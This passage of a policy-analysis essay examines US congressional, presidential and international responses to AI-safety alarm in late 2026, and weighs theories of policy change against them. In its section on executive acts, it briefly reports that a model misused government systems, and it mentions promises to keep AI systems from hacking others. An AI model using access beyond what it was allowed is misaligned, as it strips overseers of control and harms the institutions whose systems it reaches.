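For a few days, a bipartisan law seemed close. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By the 16th, four days after Amodei's essay, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterms had nearly gone. On the 29th, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill. Any markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and January.

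The parties disagreed about how much to demand of companies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with anything weaker. She was not part of the negotiations, though she had commented on earlier versions. Republicans stressed the industry's role. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves before Congress turned some of their rules into law.

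The Senate also had little time. John Barrasso, its second-ranking Republican, cited a crowded schedule and did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had barely touched on AI regulation, three days after the head of a leading company had warned about the loss of the internet. Kennedy thought passing an AI bill was impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session.

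Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to have more seats in January. Leicht had predicted this early in the year. But this is an inference from their interests, and at least one of them, Klobuchar, kept negotiating.

### The president's objections

Trump opposed new restrictions from the start of the alarm. On 14 September he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations a week later he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that whoever won the race would win outright. On this view, an international agreement would give other countries power over American companies.

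He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Events in June had shown that this was partly true. But a president can choose not to use such powers, and the laws behind them serve other purposes. Export controls, for instance, exist to keep technology from foreigners, not to determine whether a model is safe for Americans.

Economic interests probably mattered as well. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. In 2025, AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data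 centre expansion* (2026). Donations alone are a poor explanation for Trump's dismissal of the danger, because OpenAI's chief executive had just asked for a slowdown.

On 29 September, the day the Senate standstill became public, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and to try to keep their systems from hacking others. Trump compared the document to a constitution. It did not include compulsory testing or the power to block a model, both of which Anthropic had asked for 17 days earlier.

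### The summit with China

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. Sanders wanted the two leaders to agree on a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for basic inspections and safety standards. The two governments agreed to neither, but they did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" for all AI.

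Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would call for a message or what the message should contain. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs but quoted experts who thought working groups could keep problems from escalating. The channel closely resembles the emergency contacts Chatham House had recommended. It commits neither country to any limit on development, so it is weak evidence that a treaty would be politically feasible in either country.

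### The elections and the end of the year

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which the law firm sent to clients two weeks later, gives them 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. Those totals leave out ten House seats and one Senate seat. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children, though Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue. Technology shares nevertheless lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

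The elections made it much easier to pass a bill through Congress but only somewhat easier to enact one, because the president can veto it. On WilmerHale's figures, if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need five Republican senators to end debate, down from 13 before the elections. Overriding a veto would take 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that only light regulation is likely to survive the president's veto, and welcomes that.

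In the lame-duck weeks, legislators produced stronger proposals than they had in September. By 4 December there were three serious frontier AI bills: Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and a revised version of Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the decision to leave state laws in place a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, since the original FRONTIER Act did override some state rules. That change may have lost the bill the support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with Trahan but was not formally on the new version.

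Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce these in January. In effect, they were preparing drafts for an opportunity they expected a month later.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, published deadlines for the September promises. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board hold a review. Stan points out that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

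Members also made plans for the new Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are forming a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Unlike a caucus, which is a voluntary group of members, the atomic energy committee could send bills to both chambers. It also became part of the policy monopoly that protected nuclear power for decades, so supporters of strict AI rules might not want to copy it exactly.

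### Bills, laws and executive acts

| Kind of action | Examples from June to early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bills and drafts | FRONTIER Act, Sanders and Casar bill, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft | None unless enacted |
| Federal laws on frontier AI | None | None |
| State laws | Illinois's audit law, signed in July | Binding in Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
| Compulsory executive acts | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Binding until the department lifted them |
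| Voluntary arrangements | June access framework, September accord, December deadlines | None directly |
| Agreements with China | Dialogue and incident channel | Political promises |

The Trump administration may also have made incident reporting compulsory for all AI companies by executive action. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) states that it did so on 9 October, with unclear penalties, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had misused government systems. AiSeek is an automated news site, which is weak evidence for so large a change.

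Voluntary promises can also gain some legal weight. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that announced an audit but never carried it out might have to explain why to all three.

Existing powers worked much faster than new law. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market at once, and the accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. By 7 December, 86 days after the essay, Congress had not finished a bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed the Act in June 2027, its main duties would start in December 2028, well after the six to twelve months that Amodei's warning covered.

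But the fast measures were also the weakest or the easiest to undo. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 19 days, and the accord has no penalties.

AI companies also had more access to the government than campaign groups did. The heads of Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia had lunch at the White House before signing the accord, as did Brockman of OpenAI, and the task force settled its deadlines in a meeting with the companies. Campaign groups, meanwhile, were writing letters to ask what was in the June framework. As advocates of pre-positioning would expect, people the White House trusted shaped the government's response, but these people ran AI companies.

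### How the theories did

Several of the measures predated the alarm. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed testing in 2025, the FRONTIER Act dated from July, and the Thune and Klobuchar talks drew on a bill from the previous Congress. By 10 June, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly political institutions respond to AI. The Sanders and Casar text was new, but campaigners had been asking for a ban on superintelligence for a year.

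| Idea | What it led one to expect | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's three streams | A ready proposal advances when a recognised problem meets receptive politics | People saw a problem and had proposals, but the president was hostile and the Senate divided |
| Leicht's forecast | Little federal legislation before the midterms, then a window from January 2027 | No federal law before the midterms |
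| Punctuated equilibrium | Attention and bills rise well before laws change, then perhaps a burst | Many bills and no burst |
| Chatham House on crises | Governments use the tools they have, and binding international rules need a severe crisis | Export controls, a voluntary accord and a hotline |
| Pre-positioning | Existing drafts decide what a crisis law contains | Older drafts got attention but no vote |
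| Threshold models | A few visible people can set off a sudden wave | Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of four rival companies had called for restraint |

Leicht's forecast deserves the most credit because it gave dates in advance, although its harder half has yet to be tested. The other half was a fairly safe prediction, since Congress seldom passes a major disputed law in the weeks before an election.

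Kingdon's framework fits the events of the autumn well, but, as its critics would expect, it would have fit equally well if a testing law had passed in September. Punctuated equilibrium theory has the same problem, because it predicts that most six-month periods will pass without a burst of policy change.

These months are a more useful test of pre-positioning. Hawley and Blumenthal had a finished bill with a sponsor from each party, and the public was frightened, but they still could not get a vote. Because no law passed, this does not refute the claim that existing drafts shape the laws passed in a crisis. It does suggest that supporters had prepared the wrong thing, or at least too little. The Senate had several texts, but none that enough members of both parties had already agreed to. Negotiating one takes longer than the four days between Amodei's essay and the report that time had run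 out.

The threshold models fit what company leaders said. Coxon had no position that obliged others to follow, Hubinger was more senior, and Amodei ran the company, so each made it easier for the next person to speak. The leaders may also have been reacting separately to the same incidents. In either case, a company gives up little by saying everyone should slow down while it can wait for its rivals to go first. Martin calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone.

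The need for agreement between the parties, enforced by leaders who controlled which bills came up for a vote, stopped every frontier AI bill before it could face a filibuster or a veto. After the elections, the president's veto becomes the main obstacle, because ending a filibuster takes five Republican senators and overriding a veto takes twelve. Supporters can therefore write a bill that Trump would sign, persuade him to sign a stronger one, or wait for his successor. Sanders has already turned to the next presidential campaign. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him saying that candidates have to start talking about a ban now. Leicht expected this kind of campaigning to close the policy window.

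### Three ways to read these months

One reading is that advocates missed their chance. Alarm peaked in mid-September, no bipartisan deal was ready, and government and industry leaders could soon point to an accord. By December much of Congress's interest in AI had turned to Nvidia. Committees in both chambers questioned its chief executive about chips that may have reached China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings. Legislators could spend the spring on chip smuggling and never get to frontier models.

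Others see the early stage of a longer window. The bills got stronger after September, and their sponsors stopped offering to override stricter state laws. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55 percent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. However, these figures don't measure how much the issue matters to voters, and weak Republican support undercuts the case for optimism. By 4 December, the three main bills had only one Republican sponsor between them, on SAFE.

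A more suspicious view is that the companies used the alarm to shape their own rules. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, complained that technology executives fund politicians' campaigns and write the laws that regulate them. The accord supports this view, since the companies choose and hire their own auditors.

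Other facts fit less well with the view that AI companies only want to look responsible. Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block its models, though it could have looked responsible by asking for less. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Still, a large developer might accept a strict law if smaller rivals found it harder to obey.

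These accounts can be true together. Companies may have shaped the September accord during a policy window that advocates missed, and another window could still open in January.

The new Congress will provide better evidence. Suppose someone thinks a missed window and an early stage are equally likely. They give a frontier bill an 80 percent chance of a committee markup by June 2027 if this is an early stage, and a 30 percent chance if the window was missed. A markup would raise their probability of an early stage from 50 to about 73 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.1). Without one by then, the probability would fall to about 22 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.9). These figures are invented, but anyone who favours one of the readings could write down their own now. Republican sponsors would be more informative than a markup, because Democrats will control the committees and can hold a markup without Republican support.

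One could judge the companies by how they respond to a bill that would burden them. A developer that supported SAFE's embedded evaluators and liability rules in committee would be hard to accuse of writing its own rules. One that praised regulation in general while telling members of Congress that the accord was enough would confirm that suspicion. The companies' quarterly federal lobbying reports will list the bills they worked on but not their positions, so witness testimony and leaked amendments may reveal more.

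The audits are another test of whether the voluntary system can restrain companies. It will have done so if an auditor hired under the accord finds a serious fault and the company holds back a model as a result. If every audit ends in approval, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the models were safe or the audits were weak unless they know what the auditors examined.
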